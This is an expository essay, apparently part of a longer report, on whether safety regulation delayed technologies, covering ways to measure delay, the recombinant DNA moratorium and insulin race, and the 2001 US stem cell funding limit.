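# Whether safety regulation delayed past technologies, and what this implies for AI forecasts

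## What it means for regulation to delay a technology

Governments regulate new technologies to limit the harm they may do. They license nuclear reactors, require trials of medicines and implants, and decide where drones may fly. Research may also need ethics review, in which a committee judges whether a project is acceptable before work begins. Economists and historians have long disagreed about how such rules affect the pace of technical change. The rules may delay an invention, push the work abroad, or change what people build without affecting the timing. The dispute matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because anyone who forecasts when advanced AI will arrive has to assume something about what governments will do in the meantime.

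No general claim that regulation helps or hinders innovation holds up. CERRE's *Designing Innovation Friendly Regulation* (2026), a paper from a European think tank on regulation, rejects both the idea that deregulation is a general cure for Europe's weak competitiveness and the idea that regulation inherently drives innovation. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because people use "delay" for several different quantities.

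### Two dates, one of them unobserved

A delay is the date on which a technology actually arrived minus the date on which it would have arrived without the rule. Nobody observes the second date. It belongs to the counterfactual, the course events would have taken had the rule never existed, so every figure for a delay contains an estimate. "Arrived" also needs a milestone, such as the first demonstration, the first lawful sale or use by half the market. For a given milestone *m*:

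$$\text{delay}_m = T_m(\text{with the rule}) - T_m(\text{without the rule})$$

An invented example shows how much depends on *m*. Country A requires long trials before anyone may sell a new hearing implant, while Country B does not.

| Milestone | Without A's rule | With A's rule | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | 2000 | 2000 | none |
| World's first sale (in B) | 2005 | 2005 | none |
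| First lawful sale in A | 2006 | 2008 | 2 years |
| Use by half of A's market | 2014 | 2024 | 10 years |

The two-year delay in the third row is the time the trials take. The trials also cost money, so fewer makers enter the market, prices stay high and hospitals train fewer surgeons. These effects lengthen the delay to ten years by the last row. Depending on which row they use, a critic of the rule can correctly say it caused a ten-year delay and a defender can correctly say it caused none.

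If B's plans do not depend on A's rule, the rule can delay the world's first sale only if A would have sold first, and by no more than A's lead over B. For example, if B had been on course to sell in 2007 instead of 2005, A would have sold first, in 2006, and its rule would have delayed the world's first sale by one year, to 2007. But B's plans may well depend on A's rule. Makers in B might need A's customers to justify the investment, in which case B would sell later too. Or A's engineers might move to B and help it sell sooner.

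Researchers have not settled on milestones either. In *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018) found no agreed definition of invention, market entry or widespread use. Thresholds for widespread use ranged from 1 to 50 percent of a market. They set theirs at 20 percent of a product's peak use, which 13 technologies took a median of 32 years from invention to reach. The car took 69 years, only 23 of them before the Ford Model T, which they used to mark market entry.

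One of the 13, the combined-cycle gas turbine, is a real counterpart to the invented implant. It is a power station that uses the waste heat of a gas turbine to drive a second, steam turbine. Manufacturers sold the first large ones in Japan and France in 1970. A European rule restricted the burning of natural gas for electricity from 1975 to 1990, and Britain's first commercial plant of this kind opened only in 1990, so the rule can have delayed it by at most 15 years. The delay it caused may have been much shorter. Gross and colleagues blame the restriction only "in part", and the British government opened up the electricity market at about the time the rule ended. The turbines then reached widespread use in Britain in five years, while wind, nuclear and solar power took 18 to 21 years from market entry in their lead countries. A country that waits can make up some of the lost time by buying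 a machine that others have already improved.

Medical devices are a larger example of technology reaching one country later than others. Kadakia, Lalani and colleagues (2024), in *Market of First Launch for High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices*, looked at 230 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2013 and 2023. Of these, 184 had reached patients abroad first. For the 121 with a known foreign date, US approval came a median of 5.1 years later. The FDA's review took a median of about one year. The rest of the gap includes any extra trials the FDA wanted and any time the makers spent deciding whether to enter the US market, but the dates alone don't show how much time each took.

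Such figures also leave out whatever never arrived. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, studied coronary stents, the small mesh tubes that hold open a heart artery, between 2004 and 2013. Where a stent reached both markets, European doctors had it ten months before American ones. But 81 percent of the stents on sale in Europe never entered the United States at all. For those the delay has no end date, and an average over the others passes them by. (They were mostly minor products, with 23 percent of European use between them.)

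### Delay, relocation and change of form

Relocation is the movement of research, production or first use to a country with looser rules. It can happen without delaying when a technology first arrives anywhere in the world. One of these activities can also move without the others. Many stent makers, for example, are American companies that sold first in Europe, so first use moved while the companies stayed in the United States. A launch abroad is weak evidence of relocation by itself, since a company may have had other reasons to start there.

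Regulation changes the form of a technology when it affects which version people build, who builds it, or what they use it for. *Regulation and Innovation* (Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah, 2025), a review of the empirical literature, distinguishes two ways firms redirect their work. Broad requirements tend to produce "compliance innovation", new products or processes designed to meet the rule, while narrow ones tend to produce "circumventive innovation", designed to escape it. Regulation can also change who does the work, because a fixed compliance cost is a greater burden for a small firm than for a large one.

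Delay is harder to define when regulation changes the form a technology takes. If a rule leads makers to abandon a cheap, risky implant and sell a safer one four years later, it has delayed the first implant of any kind by four years. It has also prevented the risky version altogether, and may have brought the safer one forward. Anyone measuring the delay therefore has to specify which version counts as the milestone.

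### How rules slow a technology, and how they may speed it

The most obvious delay occurs when a finished product has to wait for an official review, or for a trial that the maker would not otherwise have run. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, a 2017 paper on American medical devices, found that the first device in a new category spent 34 percent longer in approval than the next one, or 7.2 months. Waiting also reduces profit. Patents run from the date of filing, as *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* points out, so a longer assessment leaves fewer years of protected sales, and European law has no way to give device makers that time back. Some projects will never start because of this lost profit.

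Compliance costs can delay a technology even when nobody has to wait for approval, because staff and money go into tests, records and lawyers instead of the next design. A small firm may drop a product over a cost that a large firm in a rich market might hardly notice. A modest cost can therefore delay mass use by far more than it delays the first sale.

Uncertainty about regulation can delay a technology even when no rule is in force. The National Academies' *Abstract of “The Impact of Regulation on Innovation in the United States”* distinguishes policy uncertainty, which arises when a firm expects a future regulation, from compliance uncertainty, which regulation can also create. In either case, a firm that cannot recover the money it spends on a factory has good reason to wait before building. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds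 back innovation*, regard this as the most consistent finding in an otherwise mixed literature. The device figures fit their view. Technical novelty explained little of the extra time that pioneers' devices took to be approved, and approvals sped up after the regulator published clear guidance. This suggests that unclear procedure contributed more to the delay than strict standards did.

The last kind of regulatory delay comes from bans and moratoriums. A moratorium suspends an activity pending further study or rules, and researchers may adopt one voluntarily or have one forced on them. The delay to the technology can be shorter than the moratorium if people prepare in the meantime, or longer if specialists leave the field.

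Rules can also bring a milestone forward, and the best-documented way is by increasing trust. Grennan and Town found that when a stent already on sale in Europe entered the larger trials that the FDA required, European doctors' use of it rose and became steadier over the following months. Stents outside those trials showed neither pattern. Doctors seem to have valued the evidence, so the requirement that delayed first use in America also encouraged wider use in Europe. Liability law may have a similar effect. Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah report that strict liability can deter radical new products, while moderate liability can help them by making buyers more confident.

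Regulation can also speed up a technology by preventing accidents, at least in principle. One disaster can turn the public against a whole industry, including its careful firms, and a rule that prevents the disaster avoids the years of delay that the backlash would have caused. This is hard to test because there is no record of an accident that didn't happen. Common standards can speed up adoption too. When every maker uses the same connector or radio frequency, buyers don't have to worry about choosing the wrong one. But a standard set too early can lock in a poor design.

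### Inferring what would have happened

The simplest evidence is a dated history, which lists when scientists proposed an idea, when the rule came in and when the product appeared. The dates can rule out some explanations and limit the possible delay. A rule from 1975 did not delay a sale in 1970, and the dates show that the British gas turbine delay was at most 15 years. They cannot show how long the delay was within that limit because of confounders, which are other causes that changed at the same time as the rule and could explain the same outcome. Confounders are a serious problem in comparisons between whole countries. Europe has stricter technology rules than the United States and fewer giant technology firms, but Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen note that it also has smaller venture capital markets and a patchwork of national laws.

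Another option is to ask companies, whose managers know which projects they dropped but also have an interest in lighter rules. Until recently, the claim that Europe's device regulation reduces innovation rested largely on what companies themselves reported, according to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*.

A better method is a natural experiment, in which a rule change affects one group but not a similar one, so the second group shows roughly what would have happened to the first without the change. The standard illustration comes from the early 1990s, when New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. The economists David Card and Alan Krueger compared fast-food restaurants on either side of the border and found no effect on the number of employees (Nobel Prize, *Natural experiments help answer important questions*, 2021). *Regulating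 the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) applied the same idea to safety rules. The FDA had loosened its requirements for some established types of medical device and not for others, and the loosened types then attracted more and better new technology.

Such comparisons usually use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that makers of a newly regulated device launched 50 products a year before the rule and 30 after it, a fall of 20. Over the same years, makers of a similar, unregulated device went from 40 to 35. That fall of five evidently had some other cause, so the method subtracts it from the 20 and attributes the remaining fall of 15 to the rule. This assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the rule both groups would have changed by the same amount. Researchers can check whether the groups moved together before the rule, but not whether they would have continued to do so without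 it.

Difference-in-differences miscounts when a rule causes research to relocate, and relocation is one of the effects to be measured. Suppose countries A and B each host 100 research projects, A passes a strict rule, and 20 projects move to B. A now has 80 and B has 120. The method subtracts B's change from A's and estimates a loss of 40, although A lost 20 and the world lost none. Celli, Cerqua and Pellegrini (2026), in *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals*, examine an alternative that needs no comparison group. It forecasts A's projects from A's own past and compares the forecast with the actual number. This avoids the double counting, but it assumes the old trend would have continued without the rule. Celli, Cerqua and Pellegrini trust it mainly over the short term, and a ten-year delay is well beyond that.

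A more technical worry arises when rules reach different places in different years. The older difference-in-differences formula can give some of the affected places a negative weight, so it may show harm even if every true effect was a benefit. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, recalculated 1,430 estimates from 116 economics papers. Newer methods reversed the sign in 12 to 15 percent of comparisons, but only 3 to 4 percent had both a reversal and a statistically significant difference between the two estimates. This problem therefore does not make older studies unusable. The recalculation did not test for failures of parallel trends, which are the more serious danger.

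Even a sound natural experiment seldom measures the length of a delay directly. It measures products launched, patents or money invested, and researchers need a further assumption to convert those into a delay. If a rule cuts the pace of work by a fraction *f*, work that would have taken *N* years at a steady pace takes *N*/(1 − *f*) years. A 20 percent cut stretches ten years to twelve and a half. But the delay to a milestone may be very small if the lost projects were the least promising ones, or much longer if they included a crucial one. The result also describes only the group that the rule change affected. Rogers studied established types of device, and a wholly new technology might respond differently.

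### The main cases

Because each method fails in its own way, the cases matter most where several kinds of evidence bear on the same technology.

- **Recombinant DNA.** In 1974 biologists called a voluntary moratorium on some gene-splicing experiments, and insulin from engineered bacteria won American approval eight years later.
- **Stem cells and embryos.** Countries set very different limits on this research, which makes it a test of relocation.
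- **Drugs and medical devices.** Regulators have changed their approval rules often enough to supply most of the natural experiments.
- **Nuclear power.** American reactors became slower and dearer to build as safety rules multiplied, and similar designs went up under other regulators.
- **Genetically modified crops.** Farmers in the United States took them up quickly from 1996, while most of Europe grew almost none.
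- **Drones.** Flight records before and after permission show how much demand a rule was holding back.
- **Self-driving cars.** Here permits, accidents and unfinished technology all compete as explanations for the slow pace.
- **Software.** Privacy law, AI rules and product launches that companies withheld from Europe give the nearest comparison to AI.

These are famous cases, and people tend to remember a technology because its regulation was dramatic, so they may not be typical.

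## Recombinant DNA: from the 1974 pause to marketed insulin

Recombinant DNA technology, or gene splicing, joins pieces of DNA from different organisms. A biologist starts with a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry and copy, and opens it with a restriction enzyme, a protein that cuts DNA at one particular sequence. Some of these enzymes leave "sticky" ends, so a gene cut with the same enzyme attaches to the opened ring and closes it. The biologist then puts the ring, now a vector (a carrier for the gene), into a bacterium, usually the gut microbe *E. coli*. As the bacterium multiplies, it copies the gene, and under the right conditions it also makes the protein the gene encodes. Stanley Cohen of Stanford University and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) worked out a simple version of this method in 1973. With it, bacteria might make human insulin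 for diabetics, who then relied on insulin from pigs and cattle.

A year later, leading biologists asked their colleagues around the world to stop some of these experiments. Biomedical researchers tend to think of this case first when anyone mentions a research moratorium, according to Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper for an American bioethics commission. The case's dates run from the first warning to a product on sale, so they limit how much delay each step can have caused.

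### The pause and the rules that replaced it

Scientists worried about the dangers of splicing genes before there was an easy way to do it. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course about a plan to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. One of the instructors telephoned Berg to object, and Berg put the experiment off indefinitely. The 1973 method then made splicing easy. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) recounts that scientists kept ringing Berg for materials, and that when he asked about the dangers of their planned experiments, many had not considered them.

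On 18 July 1974, Berg and colleagues called for a voluntary pause. In their letter, they asked scientists to defer experiments that would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins their strain did not already have, or that would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other viruses (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). For other animal genes, such as the one for insulin, they asked only that scientists weigh the experiment carefully. In practice, much of the field was more cautious than they had asked and stopped work until it could meet.

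About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. They agreed to restart most of the work under safety precautions, with stricter precautions for experiments estimated to be riskier. A new committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, immediately adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules. The NIH issued its full guidelines on 23 June 1976.

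The guidelines relied on physical and biological containment. Physical containment had four levels, ranging from P1, which was little more than ordinary laboratory practice, to P4, which required the equivalent of a military germ-warfare laboratory, with showers on the way in and out. Biological containment meant using bacteria and vectors that were unlikely to survive or spread outside the laboratory, and the NIH had to certify each vector before anyone used it. The guidelines bound only researchers with federal money, but privately funded scientists largely followed them.

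Accounts differ on how long the pause lasted. *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research* (Stern 1995) describes a two-year moratorium that ended with the guidelines of June 1976. By Fredrickson's dates, the voluntary pause lasted seven months and ended at Asilomar in February 1975. Both descriptions can be fair, because after the formal request lapsed, laboratories without the required facilities or an acceptable vector still could not do their experiments.

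Stern notes that methods related to gene splicing advanced considerably while splicing was on hold. Groups at Harvard and at Cambridge in England found much faster ways to read the sequence of a piece of DNA; the Harvard method cut the time about tenfold. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a team finished building a gene chemically from its basic units. The insulin researchers later relied on both kinds of progress, so they recovered some of the time they had lost at the start.

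Cambridge, Massachusetts, added its own delay. Harvard wanted to build a containment laboratory for recombinant DNA research, and the city council held a hearing on the plan the day the NIH published its guidelines. Two weeks later the council imposed a three-month moratorium and set up a review board of residents. After hearing more than 100 hours of testimony, the board recommended that the work go ahead under rules close to the federal ones. The council lifted the moratorium in early 1977, about seven months after imposing it.

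### The race to make insulin

Two academic groups and one company competed to make human insulin in bacteria. The academic groups were Walter Gilbert's at Harvard and the combined laboratories of William Rutter and Howard Goodman at UCSF. The company was Genentech, which Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson founded in April 1976.

The academic groups copied natural genes. A cell that makes insulin contains messenger RNA, a working copy of the gene's instructions. The researchers extracted this RNA from a pancreas or pancreatic tumour, used an enzyme to copy it into DNA, and spliced the DNA into a plasmid. They began with rat genes because the guidelines were less strict for these than for human genes.

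Axel Ullrich, a young German researcher, did the cloning at UCSF. He wanted to use pBR322, a new plasmid from Boyer's laboratory that was easier to handle than its rivals. In mid-January 1977 the NIH's committee gave pBR322 provisional approval. Ullrich heard by telephone and began the experiment. But the guidelines also required the NIH director to certify a vector, and the director had not yet certified pBR322. The UCSF researchers learned this on 4 February and continued to examine the clones they already had. By 2 March Ullrich had confirmed that one contained the rat insulin gene, the first mammalian gene anyone had cloned. On 19 March, after Rutter had spoken informally to the NIH's deputy director, Ullrich destroyed the bacteria.

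The NIH certified a different plasmid, pMB9, on 18 April. The group submitted a paper describing work in pMB9 on 9 May and announced the result to the press on 23 May. Three weeks was very fast for repeating the work, and the speed later aroused suspicion. In 1995 a federal court, ruling on the university's insulin patent, found that the published data came from the uncertified clones. It held the patent unenforceable for that reason, but an appeals court reversed that holding in 1997. The rule delayed the group by about two months on the university's account, but on the court's account it delayed only the announcement, because the scientists had repeated nothing that mattered. Cook-Deegan adds that pBR322 was the safer of the two plasmids. The NIH certified pBR322 in July 1977, once the agency had the safety data.

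Genentech instead built an insulin gene from chemicals, without using human cells. Scientists already knew the order of insulin's amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, so a chemist could design a stretch of DNA that encoded that order. The MIT team had needed nine years and 24 postdoctoral researchers to build its gene from chemicals. Keiichi Itakura, a chemist at the City of Hope medical centre near Los Angeles, cut the time to weeks.

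Stern reports that the guidelines did not cover cloning with synthetic DNA, so Genentech had to take only minimal precautions. The exemption made sense because people feared that animal DNA might carry an unnoticed tumour virus, and a synthetic gene contained only what the chemist had put there. Cloning natural human DNA would have required a P4 laboratory, which hardly any civilian scientist could use, and Genentech worked in a leased warehouse in South San Francisco.

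The exemption seems to have influenced the company's choice. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), Genentech's first investment had paid for insulin work in Boyer's laboratory. Boyer did not want to work in a P4 facility and turned instead to Itakura and his City of Hope colleague Arthur Riggs, who later recalled that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan." Yi also suggests that Boyer had seen breaches of the rules derail other projects. This is harder to reconcile with the dates, because Genentech arranged the contract in February 1977, the month the UCSF group first learned of its mistake.

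Genentech had other reasons to prefer synthesis. University biologists preferred natural genes because they wanted to learn how cells control them, and they could learn little about that from a synthetic gene. Genentech only wanted to produce the hormone, so it didn't need natural genes. The guidelines gave it another reason to use a method that already suited it, and it might have chosen synthesis even under looser rules.

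The company practised on somatostatin, a hormone with 14 amino acids, which its bacteria produced in August 1977. Insulin has 51, in two chains that the scientists had to make separately and then join. They worked around the clock, and one of them recalls in Genentech's *cloning insulin* that failure would have ended the company. They made human insulin on 24 August 1978.

Gilbert's group had meanwhile got bacteria to make rat insulin. Harvard's containment laboratory did not open until October 31, 1978, so the group had borrowed one at MIT for about a year, Gil reported that November in the student newspaper article *A Scientific Race*. The group also lost time because a graduate student spent much of 1977 on a cloning approach that did not work. After Lydia Villa-Komaroff, a more experienced researcher, took over, the group had rat insulin within six months.

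To work with the human gene, Gilbert needed a P4 laboratory, and he found one at Porton Down, the British military research centre. In the DNA Learning Center interview *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*, he remembers flying over with a complete laboratory "in a kit". The group worked there for a month and failed. Their starting material had become contaminated while they were preparing to travel, and they noticed too late to start again before their stay ended. Ullrich tried at a site in France belonging to the drug company Eli Lilly, where the rules were slightly looser, but he failed too, partly because of contamination during the journey.

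Both trips were very limited relocations. The experiments left the United States for a few weeks, while the scientists kept their jobs and laboratories at home. The rules probably reduced their chances, since contamination that would have been a setback in their own laboratory ended the attempt at Porton Down. But Stern judges that even if the Harvard team had succeeded, it would at best have roughly tied with Genentech and would have been much further from a usable product.

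### From the laboratory to the factory

Bacteria made human insulin in 1978, but the FDA approved it only in 1982, and Stern dates the first sales to 1983. This gap of about four years had little to do with the pause. Genentech spent much of 1979 increasing how much insulin each bacterium produced. Lilly, which had bought the rights, built pilot plants and ran the approval process. That process was lighter than usual because doctors had long experience with animal insulin.

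Lilly began its work before there were any federal guidelines for large-scale production, according to *Human insulin from recombinant DNA technology* (1983). In their absence, the NIH committee reviewed plans that companies submitted voluntarily. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director at the time, believed this helped prevent delays between the laboratory and the factory.

The factory stage took far longer in Germany. The chemical company Hoechst applied in 1984 to make human insulin with engineered bacteria at its Frankfurt site. In November 1989 an administrative court in Kassel halted the project because Germany had no law permitting such plants. Parliament passed one in 1990, but production started only in 1998. The lack of a law can therefore explain at most six of the fourteen years. After 1990 Hoechst still had permits to obtain, but it also had less reason to hurry, because its competitors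 had been supplying the market for years. The fourteen years are also the delay to one company's plant, and the product had first gone on sale before Hoechst applied.

### How much time each step cost

The dates give an upper limit on the delay from each step. The periods overlap and affected different experiments, so they can't be added to get a total delay.

| Step | Dates | What it held up | Most it can have cost |
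|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | July 1974 to February 1975 | New resistance and toxin genes; animal-virus DNA | 7 months |
| Interim rules | February 1975 to June 1976 | Work that needed facilities or vectors not yet available | 16 months |
| Cambridge moratorium | July 1976 to early 1977 | Work at Harvard and MIT | 7 months, in one city |
| Certification of pBR322 | January to July 1977 | Cloning with the best vector | 6 months; about 2 for the rat insulin gene |
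| P4 rule for human DNA | June 1976 to late 1978 | Cloning natural human genes | about 30 months |

For the milestone "bacteria make human insulin", only the first two rows matter much, because Genentech's method avoided the P4 rule. The delay from those two was at most 23 months, and probably much less. Genentech could not have started in 1974 even without restrictions, because it needed Itakura's fast chemistry, which built on work that the MIT team announced only in 1976. The pause had not stopped Itakura's work or the MIT team's.

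The delay to cloning the natural human insulin gene was probably longer. Researchers isolated that gene in late 1979, about a year after the NIH relaxed its rules. The UCSF group had cloned the rat version in early 1977, and by 1978 both academic teams were trying to clone the human one in borrowed laboratories abroad. Without the P4 rule, they could have tried sooner in their own laboratories.

In the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on the NIH committee, estimated that Asilomar and the committee had set recombinant DNA research as a whole back by two or three years at most. This is an insider's judgement, and Walters gives no calculation, but it is consistent with the dates. He puts much of the blame on the lack of a clear procedure for revising the 1976 guidelines, which meant that proposals to relax a rule could look like attempts to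 break it. Political pressure from Congress and the health secretary may have slowed revision further. By early 1979 even Maxine Singer, a biochemist who had helped to warn of the risks in 1973, was complaining that the rules were not loosening fast enough. The NIH loosened them in late 1978 and again in January 1980, when it put nearly all experiments at the lowest level of concern. Some of the organisers of Asilomar then proposed turning the remaining rules into a voluntary code, but the NIH instead relaxed them further and kept its committee.

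This evidence does not prove that the rules caused the delay. There is no comparison group, because the pause was worldwide and other industrial countries then tightened and relaxed their rules at roughly the same time as the United States. The difficulty of the science is an obvious confounder, because a chronology of slow progress under strict rules would look the same whether the rules or the difficulty slowed it. Berg and Singer (1995) write in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that useful products came later than people had hoped in 1975 because the experiments turned out to be harder than expected.

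Forecasts from the time are not much help either. As late as 1977, the president of Cetus, a rival biotechnology company, predicted that genetically engineered insulin was at least five years away. That was right for a product on sale, but about four years too long for bacteria that could make the hormone.

### Whether scientists obeyed

Cook-Deegan asks whether scientists respect research moratoria. On recombinant DNA, they mostly did. There are no known violations of the voluntary pause and two known violations of the guidelines, the UCSF cloning and a case at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). A third accusation, against Charles Thomas of Harvard, turned out to be confusion over paperwork, but it froze his recombinant DNA grants for five months.

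The UCLA case was deliberate. In May 1979 Martin Cline, a department head there, asked the university's ethics committee for permission to treat inherited blood disorders by putting genes into patients' cells. That committee and the one that reviewed recombinant DNA each waited for the other. To avoid the recombinant DNA review, Cline's team promised to cut the DNA into fragments so that it would no longer count as recombinant, a change that would have made the treatment less likely to work and possibly more dangerous. In July 1980, still without approval after fourteen months, Cline treated one patient in Israel and another in Italy. He used recombinant DNA after all and did not tell the patients or the Israeli hospital. Days later the UCLA committee rejected the proposal.

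The American rules still applied to Cline abroad, because they covered any molecule made with federal money and any researcher at an institution that had signed the federal agreement on human subjects. He resigned as head of department and lost several grants. The episode brought gene therapy no closer, because his method had produced only weak and temporary effects in mice. For the same reason, the ten years between 1980 and the first authorised transfer of genes into a patient, in 1990, should not be counted as a delay caused by ethics review.

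Cook-Deegan concludes that moratoria "work well in general" but that isolated individuals may break them. But there may have been other breaches besides the two known ones, which both came to light through rumours and journalists. The NIH office in charge learned of the UCSF breach from a reporter six months later. Compliance also depended on the rules being temporary. Cook-Deegan thinks scientists would have broken heavier or less flexible guidelines more often, especially as the dangers came to look speculative and the rewards grew.

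### Whether the pause was needed

James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, signed the 1974 letter and soon regretted it. By the time of Asilomar, he wanted the pause lifted with or without guidelines, and he later called it "a silly emotional response". In 1977 he compared it to the craze for fallout shelters in the early 1960s. Later experience supported his view of the physical danger. Berg and Singer themselves report that scientists had done millions of recombinant experiments in twenty years without any documented harm to public health.

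But nobody had that evidence in 1974. Walters argues that biologists then had no firm basis for estimating the harm, but knew that other laboratory microbes had infected people. Fredrickson concedes in the memoir's preface that the Asilomar restrictions "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks." The strongest argument for Watson's side is therefore that the restrictions lasted too long. A short pause to think did little harm, but the NIH could have relaxed the rules sooner if it had tested the dangers sooner.

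Berg and Singer defend the pause mainly on political grounds. They argue that scientists benefited from being open about the risks, because officials accepted guidelines that could be loosened as knowledge grew, and Congress never passed a restrictive law. By 1978 its members had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research. Berg and Singer were defending their own decision, and Berg had been less sure at the time. In 1977 he described the experience to a senator as "nightmarish and disastrous", according to Distillations.

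Another problem for their argument is that the scientists' own warning had started much of the public alarm. Cambridge held its hearing about a containment laboratory that Harvard needed because of the new rules. The pause may have protected the field from a political reaction that it had helped to provoke. But the technique was too powerful to go unnoticed for long, and the public might have reacted worse if it had heard about the risks from someone else.

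Cook-Deegan lists several reasons why the bills failed. The NIH committee was already operating and had added members from outside science. Biologists had come to agree that an accidental disaster was very unlikely. The first cloned genes, including insulin, had shown what the technology was good for. Scientists had also lobbied hard. Of these reasons, only the NIH committee owes much to Asilomar. It also helped that experiments could settle the dispute, which was about a physical risk, whereas the dispute over embryo research was about morals.

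Luck also played a part. Congress was debating the bills in the spring of 1977, while Ullrich was destroying the uncertified clones, but the breach did not become public until the end of September. Cook-Deegan thinks that if it had become public in March, Congress might have passed a law with more central and less flexible control. American biologists might then have needed an act of Congress for changes that the NIH made by revising its own guidelines.

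## Ethics rules on research: stem cells, embryos and review boards

The worldwide pause in gene splicing left no comparison group, but a later American policy is a better test. On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells. Because the limit applied to one field in one country, several research teams have since treated it as a natural experiment.

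### The 2001 limit on stem cell funding

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any of the body's more than 200 cell types, so doctors hoped to use them to replace damaged tissue. James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. Scientists had to destroy a human embryo to create a new line, a population of cells that keeps multiplying in the laboratory. Many people thought destroying embryos was wrong.

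Bush allowed federal money for research on stem cell lines that already existed, but not for deriving or studying new ones. The rule restricted only federal funding, so companies, charities and state governments could still pay for any of the work. But a scientist who used federal money for the old lines and private money for new ones had to run two separate laboratories.

Whether Bush's 2001 policy was a restriction depends on what it is compared with. The federal government had never funded research on human embryonic stem cells before 2001, and Thomson had relied on money from a company, Geron. Compared with that, Bush loosened the rules. But in August 2000, under President Clinton, the NIH had published guidelines for funding the research and invited applications, and scientists expected generous support. Most estimates of how much the policy held back research compare it with the funding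 scientists expected.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, made the most careful of these estimates. They took 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells from before the policy and measured follow-up research by later citations, since scientists normally cite the papers they build on. They sorted the citations by the country of the citing paper's main contact. For comparison, they did the same with 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off individual genes. Both fields took off in the United States in 1998, but nobody restricted funding for RNA interference, and the two fields' methods are so different that a laboratory could not easily switch between them.

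Suppose, for illustration, that before the policy, American papers cited both sets of work as often as foreign papers did. Afterwards, they cite the stem cell work only 50 percent as often as foreign papers do, and the RNA interference work 90 percent as often. America's share of biology was evidently shrinking anyway, so the method attributes only the gap between 90 and 50 to the policy, a shortfall of 44 percent relative to 90.

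The actual shortfall was 35 to 40 percent over the whole period, and most of it came early. American output was 51 percent below the expected level in 2001, 59 percent below in 2002 and 2003, and 29 percent below from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically significant.

Bush's policy can hardly have halved output in 2001, because he announced it only in August, and Furman and colleagues put the time from starting a project to publishing it at six months to a year. They point to uncertainty after the 2000 presidential election, when the new administration froze the applications that the NIH had invited. But even the election probably came too late to affect most papers published in 2001. Some of the fall may therefore have had another cause, which would also cast doubt on how much of the later shortfall the policy caused.

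The recovery depended on whether institutions could find other money. Output from the top 25 American universities fell in 2002 and 2003 but then recovered almost completely, while other institutions recovered only in part. Harvard, for example, opened a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Foreign partners also helped, as papers that Americans wrote with colleagues abroad fell behind only in 2001, while purely American papers were affected more. State governments eventually paid for a good deal of research, but their first grants came in December 2005, after the recovery had begun.

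### Whether the United States fell behind

Other researchers counted papers instead of citations and found little or no overall loss. In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) compared where scientists wrote 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells with where they wrote papers in two unrestricted fields. They also grouped other countries by whether their policies on the research were flexible or constrained.

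| Share of papers, about 1999 to 2010 | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Countries with flexible policies | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Countries with constrained policies | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The American share was as high in the restricted field as in the other two. This does not contradict the early shortfall that Furman and colleagues found. Scientists published only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells in the first five years after Thomson's, so a twelve-year total mostly reflects the years after the recovery. The two teams also measured different things, since a paper that uses stem cells need not cite the early work. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields*, note that studies based on citations to Thomson tend to show an American decline, while studies that count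 papers in which scientists derived or used the cells do not. Löser, Kobold and colleagues (2012), in *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells*, report that the American contribution stayed high throughout the decade.

Moon and Cho found a clear American decline in deriving new cell lines, the work the government had refused to fund. The American share of papers on derivation fell from 25 percent in 1998–2001 to 14 percent in 2002–2005, while its share of papers on turning stem cells into other types of cell rose from 25 to 32 percent. The numbers are small, with only 94 derivation papers in eleven years, but they suggest that the policy changed the kind of research Americans did more than the amount.

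Most studies used a few old cell lines, especially Thomson's. Critics blamed the federal rules, but it is harder to say whether the policy caused this too. *Power-Laws and the Use of Pluripotent Stem Cell Lines* points out that researchers in other countries favoured the same lines. Scientists may simply have preferred lines that others had already studied.

Some of the work moved abroad. Almost 30 percent of American papers on human embryonic stem cells had foreign co-authors, and Americans were 3.9 times as likely to work with partners in countries with flexible rules as in countries with restrictive ones. The ratio was 1.5 in the two comparison fields. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which researchers described American reluctance as an opportunity for their own countries. Work also moved within the United States. Output grew in states that funded the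 research, such as California and Massachusetts, and declined after about 2007 in states that never did.

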